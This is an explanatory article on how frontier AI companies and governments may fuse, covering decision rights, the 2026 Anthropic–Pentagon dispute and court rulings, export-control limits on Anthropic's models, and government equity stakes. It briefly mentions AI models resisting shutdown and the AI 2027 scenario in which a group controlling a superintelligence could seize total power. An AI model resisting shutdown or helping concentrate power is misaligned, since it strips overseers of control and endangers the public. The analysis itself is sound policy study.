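# Fusion of frontier AI companies and governments in accounts of the transition to AGI

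## What it means for an AI company and a government to fuse

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all mental work, and according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), many people in the industry expect it before 2030. Such a system would matter to a defence ministry at least as much as to any paying customer, so anyone who writes about its arrival has to decide what the government does. In many accounts, the leading company and the government merge or nearly merge.

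Frontier AI companies and governments are separate today, and the companies make most of the important decisions. States can regulate markets and control strategic inputs, but according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. That balance has begun to shift. In June 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked a Senate bill that would move half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund. He warned of a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. By October Trump had ruled out nationalization, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership. Asked about only taking shares, he answered "I might", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump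 says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Ownership is a poor guide to who is in charge, though. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* takes a better approach, framing the question in terms of custody, release authority, access and decision rights, with outright seizure as the extreme case.

### Decision rights, leverage and checks

The term "decision right" comes from economics. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines it as the right to decide on an action and to take it, where a "right" means that the police powers of the state will back the holder's choice. Ownership adds the right to sell the decision right and keep the proceeds. A machine operator can have the right to run a machine without the right to sell it. Similarly, an official could have the right to hold back an AI model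 even if the state owns no shares in the company. Here, a decision right means the recognised power to settle a given question, such as whether to release a model.

If the state's power is what enforces every decision right, then a company's rights against its own government depend on whether courts are willing to rule against officials and whether officials are willing to obey.

Fusion is an arrangement in which one group holds decision rights that used to be split between a company and a government, each able to refuse the other. Before fusion, the company can deny officials early access to a model, and the government can forbid a launch the company has planned. After fusion, the same group makes both decisions, so no separate party can refuse.

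Leverage is the ability to make others take account of you because you can withhold something they need. Engineers have it when they can quit and their employer can't replace them. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that American defence firms have built it up by spreading factories across key political districts, but he doubts that AGI companies will have nearly as many jobs to offer.

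A check is a person or body that can stop or expose another's decision and has a reason to do so. It has to know about the decision to do either. Congress could in principle have cut off money for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but only a handful of its leaders knew the project existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, found out after Roosevelt died. A check can also lose its reason to act if it starts to gain from the decision, which is harder to notice.

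### Six rights to look at

Most of what an AI company and a government could quarrel over comes under six headings.

- Who commands compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the compute agreements that Anthropic alone made in the eleven months to August 2026, so few can play. A government that cornered the supply could shut down every training run outside its own project without taking over any company, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out.
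- Who keeps the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that hold the model's abilities. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and need not ask again.
- Who approves release and access. These are really two questions, whether a model goes out at all and which customers get it. With its Mythos model, Anthropic kept the public out and let in selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.
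- Who writes the model specification, or Spec, the document that lays down how an AI model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Companies write their own. Microsoft AI put out a draft for its models in September 2026, and Anthropic's rules forbid its models to resist shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that is the right rule for the machine, and add that it leaves open which person holds the switch.
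- Who appoints and removes the chiefs. Whoever can sack the chief executive can probably get most of the other rights for the asking.
- Who gets the money. This is the odd one out, a claim more than a decision. The economists Fama and Jensen treat the claim on whatever remains after costs as one of the two things that distinguish one organisation from another, the other being who takes which step in a decision. The two can sit with different people. Money is on the list because it changes what the holders of the other five rights want.

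The test is whether, for each of the six, either side could say no and keep its position afterwards. Among the arrangements below, soft nationalization means the state gains increasing control of private companies through contracts, rules and emergency powers, without owning them. A joint board seats executives and officials together, like the Oversight Committee that controls the leading AI project in the scenario AI 2027. A company-state is a chartered company that also governs, taxes or makes war, as the English East India Company did. The entries give the usual form of each arrangement, and real ones vary.

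| Arrangement | Compute | Weights | Release and access | Spec | Chiefs | Money | Can each side still refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Company | Company | Company, within public rules | Company | Company | Company, after tax | Yes |
| Supply contract | Company | Company | Company | Company, with terms for the customer's own use | Company | Company | Yes, while both can walk away |
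| Soft nationalization | Company, with state orders first in line | Company, under state security rules | Increasingly the state | Disputed | Company | Company | Less and less |
| Minority stake | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company, unless the shares carry enough votes | Shared | Yes, though the state has less reason to |
| Joint board | Board | Board | Board | Board | Board | Company's owners | No |
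| Full nationalization | State | State | State | State | State | State | No: the state has absorbed the company |
| Company-state | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | No, within the territory it governs |

Regulation can be very strict without fusing a company and a government, because it adds vetoes but keeps the two separate. A regulator may forbid a launch, but it can't order the company to build the next model or appoint its chief executive, and the company can sue.

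Full nationalization counts as fusion here, even though only one partner remains, because there is no longer a separate company that can refuse the government. A company that takes over governing also counts, because no separate government is left to refuse it. Fusion can also be partial. For example, a company and a government could act as one when deciding whether to release a model but keep their finances separate.

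Rosenbacke and colleagues complain that different parties now hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with no structure connecting them. Fusion would in a sense connect them, because the people with the authority to stop the project would also be the ones building it.

### Hard cases

A government contract can grow until the supplier cannot turn it down, even though the supplier formally keeps all six rights. Bostrom describes Lockheed Martin and Boeing as being in roughly this position. The US government typically has no direct stake in such firms, yet it controls them more closely than most private companies because it is the main buyer, it issues the security clearances, and it can use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to have its orders filled first.

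Two terms from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) help describe a fused company and government. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, the gap between the two comes from information. A superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and a subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior knows enough, she chooses. If only the subordinate does, she does best to approve his proposal, provided their aims are not too far apart, because a blind choice could be worse. His choice therefore stands with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a board of officials can judge one AI decision in five, and the researchers under it can judge nine in ten. The researchers, who have no formal authority, then control the decision 72 per cent of the time.

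A joint board, or even a nationalized project, may leave the company's people in control. A dominant customer gets its real authority from the supplier's need for its money. In both cases, the charter doesn't show who has control. AI companies probably don't yet depend on the government as Lockheed does. Lichtenberg puts Anthropic's annualised revenue near $47 billion in May 2026, and a company of that size can probably lose a government contract and stay open.

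A state stake with few or no votes raises a different problem. Bostrom describes an AGI company with share classes that carry one, ten or a thousand votes per share but all share in the profits. If the state holds ten one-vote shares, other investors hold 89, and the founders hold a single thousand-vote share, the state collects 10 per cent of the profits but casts only 10 of 1,099 votes, under 1 per cent. By the six-right test this is not fusion, because only money has moved. But an article in Tech Policy Press warns that part-ownership could make officials reluctant to open investigations into an AI company or to hold it liable for harm. The state would then be a weaker check on the company, because it would keep its power to refuse but have less reason to use it.

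Fusion can also take the form of a voluntary request that companies do not feel free to decline. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies, but did not require them, to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Third Way, a think tank, objects that companies can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Yet ten days after the order, the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the administration approves private releases, according to the CNBC report behind *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The government finalised its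 testing framework in August but did not make it public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system.

An unpublished framework makes it hard to tell whether the companies can walk away or need a licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and the same standard should apply to a company's right to refuse. That right is only an assertion until a company releases a model over an official objection and keeps its business intact.

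The Fable 5 episode also shows a gap in the test, which assumes two parties, when whoever hosts the compute may also be able to refuse. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had alerted officials to a possible way around the model's safeguards, and it describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision together.

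### Three routes and two predictions

Accounts of the transition to AGI describe three ways a company and a government could fuse. In the first, executives and officials sit on one board and run the project together. In the second, a state takes a stake in a company or directs it from outside. The Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in Lichtenberg's article. In the third, a company takes on the work of government until officials can no longer do that work without it. These routes can overlap, since a stake may come with a board seat and a contract may come with both.

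People disagree much more about the result of fusion. Some expect it to concentrate power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is unlikely to become a world government in practice because its own state starts with far greater force, can monitor it, and can step in and seize it. A government-led AGI project would have no state above it to do this. Other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need, but that is a weaker protection. Sacks makes a cruder version of the argument in Fortune (2026), saying that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI more.

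The other camp expects the members of a hybrid to restrain each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a single American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, arguing that one training cluster with several decision-makers would be safer and less likely to be misused, including to concentrate power. Bostrom sees a similar benefit in what he calls a "dual veto", where the corporation and the government both keep significant power.

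Bostrom's veto works because the company and the government remain separate enough to use it, so they have not quite fused by the definition above. The partnership puts the decision-makers inside one project and relies on them to keep disagreeing. The main question is therefore whether members of a merged body can still refuse effectively. Having several people on a board is little evidence that they can do so if they all want the same thing, or if only one of them understands the question.

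### What a scenario can show

No frontier AI company has yet fused with a government, so much of the argument relies on scenarios, which are detailed stories about how events might go. In the most relevant one, AI 2027, China steals the weights of the best model from OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American industry. The theft prompts the US government to get involved, and OpenBrain's leaders sign a contract with it to keep the President's favor. In one of the two endings, the government then pools the country's leading AI projects, and a committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials controls a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans.

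A story like this can show a coherent chain of events in which each person has a motive for the next step and nobody has to act out of character. That gives some reason to doubt the view that fusion is impossible because no company would ever agree to it.

A scenario can't show how likely its chain of events is. If it needs ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is about 11 per cent. Each further detail makes the story more vivid but lowers that figure. Other chains of events may lead to the same committee, so even if AI 2027's exact sequence is unlikely, fusion may not be.

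In the happy ending of AI 2027, most people do well under the committee's rule. The takeaways published with the scenario include a warning that a group in that position could seize total power and ignore the law or the public. Both outcomes fit the same set-up, and the writers chose which one to depict, so the happy ending is not evidence that a joint board restrains its members.

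## How governments gain control of AI companies they do not own

A government can gain considerable control over an AI company by trading for it. The government wants the most capable models, secrecy about what they can do, and confidence that nobody will cut off its access during an operation. The company wants chips, electricity, building permits, contracts and foreign markets, all of which officials influence. It also wants help against rivals who steal or copy its models, and some protection from lawsuits if a model does serious damage.

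Neither the government nor the company can be sure how much the other needs it. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told Anthropic's executives that he had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over his department. At the same meeting he praised the "exquisite capabilities" of Claude, Anthropic's model. Both remarks appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Having other suppliers helps the government less when one model is clearly the best, so each side's bargaining power probably depends most on how far that model is ahead of the others.

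### The levers

Reporting duties take the least control from a company. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to tell officials about their safety tests and large compute clusters. Such a duty leaves decisions with the company but gives overseers information they can act on. It was also easy to remove because it rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies now voluntarily share their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Even this voluntary arrangement is sensitive. The Cairo Review notes that the department published a web page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined, then quickly removed it.

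Security clearances give the government a partial veto over who runs a company's secret work and how the company guards any model weights used in it. Under the federal rules for contractors who handle classified information, officials decide which sites can hold secrets and who can work there, and a cleared company's senior managers need clearances too. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The veto covers only secret work, and a company that sells mainly to ordinary businesses can operate without a clearance.

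Procurement gives the government a say over terms of use, under ordinary contracting law. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract to buy AI. A supplier that signs such a contract gives up its right to prohibit particular uses by that customer. This gives the government no control if the supplier would rather lose the contract. Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, which per year was about 0.2 per cent of the company's annualised revenue in May 2026.

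Blacklisting makes the threat bigger because it reaches the supplier's other customers. Two statutes allow it: section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote in 2010 to protect military networks from sabotage, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An official who finds a "supply chain risk" can keep a company's products out of sensitive systems even when another contractor would have brought them in. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company formally keeps the right to make its own decisions, but it stands to lose more business if it uses that right. The government, for its part, loses the product.

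Export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive technology. Under its regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. A company that can't check its users' nationality may have to block everyone, so a rule about foreigners can determine whether a model is released at all. Officials can use the controls to stop a company from supplying a model, but not to make it supply one. The Cairo Review adds that each intervention makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because customers see them as less exposed to decisions in Washington.

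No statute gives officials the power to approve model releases. They can still ask a company to hold a model back, and the company has to guess what permits, contracts and goodwill it would lose by refusing.

### What the Defense Production Act can and cannot do

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the start of the Korean War, requires companies to accept the government's priority orders and fill them first. The President can also allocate scarce materials, which might plausibly include AI chips, and use loans and purchases to expand an industry. The Act also lets the government demand information, and Biden's reporting duty relied on this power. Companies get some protection too. A company that breaks a private contract to obey a government order has a defence if the other customer sues, and companies that cooperate under a government-approved agreement have a defence against antitrust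 claims. The original Act also allowed officials to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

The Defense Production Act is a strong tool for getting the government's orders filled first. In AI 2027, the President uses it to shift rival companies' compute to OpenBrain. Hegseth threatened to use it differently, warning Anthropic that he might invoke the Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions on use.

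It is far from clear that the law allows this. The Commerce Department's regulations for priority orders let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions are regular terms, and that a version of Claude retrained to suit the military is an item it doesn't supply. But the same regulations let the Commerce Department order a supplier to accept anyway. The retraining argument may also be weak, because the restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, so the government could have got what it wanted without changing the model. Hegseth never carried out the threat, and the legal question remains open.

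### Soft nationalization and its stages

The case for expecting soft nationalization is that private American companies lead the field, their systems will matter more and more to national security, and the US government treats technological superiority as one of its highest priorities. On this view, the government will keep adding controls as events seem to demand them. It will probably stop short of ownership, because the parent companies are worth trillions of dollars, their AI work is hard to separate from their other business, and American politicians dislike taking over businesses. Officials also have less reason to buy a company if they can already control what they care about, such as cyberweapons or what reaches China.

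Sceptics reply that this argument treats AI as a normal industry, and that a government that believed superintelligence was close would find a way around compensation claims and share prices. Defenders of the argument accept that it might, but expect politicians to take several years to become that alarmed and to use softer measures in the meantime. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how quickly officials will become alarmed. Some have at least begun to consider nationalization. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

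The same article lays out a path in three stages. It begins with visibility, meaning reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large compute clusters. Next comes conditional permission, where officials get a say over certain deployments, over who may use a model and over the release of weights. Operational integration follows: classified development, military dependence on the models, secure sites for some of them, and government direction of part of the company's capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this falls short or a crisis intervenes. Four triggers could push Washington towards the third stage or past it:

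- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, automated research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls a general release unsafe. Mythos was an early case.
- Officials learn about a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or can't evaluate it for themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning, and demand assured access and the power to override the supplier.
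- A shock arrives from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large loophole in the controls on compute.

Part of the third stage arrived before the second. Defence and intelligence users had a dedicated version of Claude, called Claude Gov, from March 2025, more than a year before the White House set up any review of new models. This makes the stages less useful as an early warning, because a company can be doing extensive classified work while officials still have no formal say over its releases. The military trigger may also be partly met, since Trump gave the heaviest users six months to comply when he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic.

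According to The Cairo Review, AI companies will most likely end up resembling today's defence industry, with private owners, public dependence, security clearances and government priority in a crisis.

### Anthropic's two red lines

By 2025 Anthropic was about as close to the US security establishment as an AI company could get. Its usage policy for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Officials gave the company clearance and a $200 million agreement with those two limits in place.

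The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by email, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

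Officials were specifically worried about needing Anthropic's permission during a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A general would understandably dislike having to call a supplier in the middle of a mission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

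On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. It refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal supply-chain designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

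The other companies were more willing to accept the demand. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that Google signed a deal that spring for "any lawful governmental purpose", the same terms that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted. A single company's refusal can protect its own products from a use it objects to, but it does little to stop that use if three competitors will sell instead.

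### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two blacklisting laws go to different courts. In an early ruling on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict.

Anthropic won almost all of its case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 27 August the court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before doing so. The court also threw out the designation under the 2010 law. That law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and officials could not show that Anthropic had any means of doing so. Once Claude is running on a military system, the company can't alter it, shut it down or read what users type. The judge pointed out that Hegseth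 had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which treats a company as essential to national security. That is hard to reconcile with calling the same company a potential saboteur within one week. But she accepted that the department was free to buy from whomever it liked.

On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the ruling. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The lack of an off switch did not help Anthropic, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department can't keep using old models forever. The majority also rejected the free-speech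 claim, reasoning that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term he considered essential.

The difference in wording explains much of the split over the two designations, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted, but his motive may matter less than the rule for predicting how companies will behave. If training a model counts as manipulating it, almost any AI supplier that limits how customers use its products could fit the definition. Judge Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

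On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, but the one under the 2010 law does not.

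### Mythos, the June order and Fable 5

While the government was fighting Anthropic in court, it was trying to get access to the company's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced the model's restricted release on 7 April and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei met senior White House staff ten days later. Soon the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

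Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos any further. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Transformer, officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both the government and more customers. The White House had no legal power to block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but doing so would have risked further damage to an already bad relationship.

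Trump then tried to formalize the arrangement in an executive order. He was due to sign it on 21 May but pulled out, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer could share it with other trusted partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

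Under the signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director uses secret tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government early access, and officials help them pick the trusted partners who get access next. A 30-day period runs from government access to partner access, so the public may have to wait longer.

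The order also states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, but two other clauses limit the protection this gives companies. One preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and the other, standard in such orders, prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. A company that felt forced into the voluntary scheme therefore could not sue on the basis of that statement. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and partner lists.

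The government used its existing powers almost at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June, and the export-control directive followed three days later. Anthropic said that the government believed it had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards but had supplied no evidence or specifics. The company considered the problem too limited to justify a broad restriction. Amazon Web Services, which reportedly raised the alarm, belongs to one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it is hard to dismiss the warning as an attempt to harm a rival. The Cairo Review calls the restriction temporary and suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. An AI company that rents its compute has to worry that its cloud provider will report what it notices to others.

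The arrangement has become more settled since June, but no more public. Officials finished the unpublished testing framework by the order's deadline of 1 August but would not say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In the same week, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described members of Congress attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy while the big technology companies offered ideas that would let them keep getting federal contracts. By late August the NSA's deputy director was saying that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but he would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

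### Should officials have this power?

There is a good case that governments should have some control over AI companies. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, most of the damage from a bad release will fall on people who never dealt with the company, and the company will pay for only a fraction of it. Its executives also lack the intelligence reports that might show who is trying to infiltrate the company. By withholding Mythos from the public, Anthropic had already accepted that some models are too dangerous to treat as ordinary products. A company that accepts this needs to justify letting its own staff alone decide whether to release them.

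The military version of the case is about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be certain what capabilities they have. This objection seems right about the demand for exceptions by telephone, but it works less well against a limit that both sides wrote into a contract in advance, since a commander can plan around that. It also gives no reason to punish a supplier that offers to leave, rather than just replace it.

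Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objects to how officials use this power. He called the Mythos request "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A company can prepare for a licence if it knows the threshold, the deadline and who decides, but in April it knew none of these. Ball had already signed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit in March. Because he worked for the administration, his objection is some evidence that the complaint isn't merely partisan. Transformer adds that Trump's supporters may be comfortable with so much discretion today but won't be if a Democrat inherits it.

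A separate problem arises when the same state is both a customer and an overseer. In its request to limit access to Mythos, the White House cited both fear of misuse, which is a regulator's concern, and worry that the supplier would run short of capacity, which is an ordinary concern for a customer. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of the request was about safety.

The June order creates the same conflict within the NSA. The agency decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered and gets to see them first, but its work also includes breaking into foreign networks. If it finds that a new model can exploit a flaw in common software, it has reason to get the flaw fixed but also to keep it secret and use it. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it previews, which may address this conflict, but the details are left to the unpublished framework.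 One argument for giving the NSA this role is that few people elsewhere in government understand offensive hacking well enough to run the tests. A civilian agency could borrow NSA staff to run them and still make the final decision. The signed order moves slightly in that direction by adding the Commerce Secretary to the people the framework's drafters must consult.

### Is this fusion?

Most of the six decision rights are still where they were. Anthropic appoints its own chiefs, keeps its own revenue and commands its own compute, even if the White House had opinions about sharing that compute out. It also still decides what its models are for. It kept its two red lines through an ultimatum, a presidential ban and a blacklisting. A fused company could not have done that, and a fused government would not have needed to try. (Equity stakes would change the picture for money, and perhaps for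 the chiefs.)

Custody of the weights is less clear-cut. Anthropic can neither see nor switch off a copy of Claude running on a military system, so the red lines hold there only while the department honours the contract or a court enforces it. The company's leverage comes from the next version. This leverage is considerable while models improve this quickly, but the D.C. Circuit majority also identified it as the risk.

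Control over release and access has moved furthest toward governments. Officials and executives increasingly make these decisions together in private, which is how fusion over a single right might begin. The Fable 5 dispute suggests that this fusion has not yet happened, because Anthropic objected openly and the government had to use a legal power to get its way, which would not happen if the two acted as one. A quiet agreement would be a more worrying sign of fusion than a public fight, particularly if companies found that government review also slowed down their smaller rivals.

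"Regulation" isn't quite the right word for all this either, because a regulated company can read the rule, argue that it has complied and appeal if it loses. Anthropic could do something like that over its red lines only because Hegseth signed a written decision under a named statute. If he had relied on a phone call and the company had given way, neither court would have had anything to review.

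## Government ownership stakes in AI companies

The effect of a government's stake in a company depends on which rights come with the shares, and the government and the company can negotiate almost all of them. A government can own a large part of a company and have almost no say in how it operates. The US government, for example, is the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, but it has agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. The US government owns no part of Anthropic, but it still influenced who could use the company's models in 2026.

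### What a stake can carry

An ordinary share entitles its owner to part of any dividend the board pays. Fast-growing technology companies often pay none, so their shareholders make money only by selling shares for more than they cost. Most shares also carry a vote on who sits on the board, on mergers and on changes to the company's charter. The board and executives, not shareholders, normally decide whether to release an AI model and how to guard its weights, so a shareholder who wants to change those decisions needs enough votes to replace directors.

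Large investors often negotiate extra rights, such as a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or access to internal plans. They can also accept shares without votes. Ordinary shareholders don't fully control the board at OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. A government with a few per cent of either company would therefore have little influence over who runs it, even if its shares carried full votes.

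| Holding | Money | Chiefs | Compute, weights, release and Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | In proportion to the shares | Little or no say | No say |
| Golden share | Usually none | Sometimes one director | A veto over whatever the terms name |
| Voting majority | In proportion to the shares | Elects the board | Indirect, through the board |
| Full public ownership | All of it | Appoints and removes them | All of it, within the law |

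A golden share is a small holding with special rights, usually a veto over named decisions. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the share lets officials veto plant closures and certain other business decisions, but it is unclear whether they will want something similar from AI companies. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned its chief executive that the government would block the plan, the Wall Street Journal reported. Chinese state funds hold comparable stakes in some internet companies.

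A golden share in an AI company could give the government a veto over the release of new models or the transfer of weights abroad. The government could stop a release but couldn't order one, so the arrangement would work more like a licence than a merger. Unlike a licensing law, which applies to everyone, a golden share lets the company and the government agree on who holds the veto. US Steel's charter, for example, gives it to Trump by name while he is President.

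### The Intel stake

In August 2025, the US government bought 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, without new money from Congress. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) explains, the administration bought the shares with unspent grants from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

Under the terms Intel announced, the government gets no board seat or special information, and with limited exceptions it votes as the board recommends. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at a fixed price of $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51 per cent within five years. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). If Intel sold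 its factories now, the government could buy shares at about a fifth of their market price, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore gives Intel a strong reason to keep its factories, as officials want, even though the government has little real voting power.

The same rise increased the value of the government's holding from $8.9 billion to more than $40 billion. Chip stocks in general did well over the period, so the state's involvement may have contributed little to the gain. Intel is also a weak precedent for AI companies because it was struggling and wanted the cash, while the leading AI companies can raise money elsewhere. The CHIPS Act gave officials a legal way to acquire the Intel shares, whereas Axios reports that a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new Act of Congress.

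### The talks of 2026

Semafor reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first offered the administration shares in his company in 2025. He had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, which are federally seeded investment accounts for children. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) includes a version of the idea. Its "Public Wealth Fund" would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth and invest in both AI companies and businesses that use their software. Tech Policy Press complained that the mechanisms were vague.

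Trump took up the idea on 5 June. Lichtenberg reported him saying of the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." He promised to gather 12 or 15 executives to discuss it, but had not done so by the middle of the month. Semafor found his cabinet divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The choice affects control as well as money, because individual accounts could scatter any votes among millions of people, while a state-owned fund would give them all to whoever ran it.

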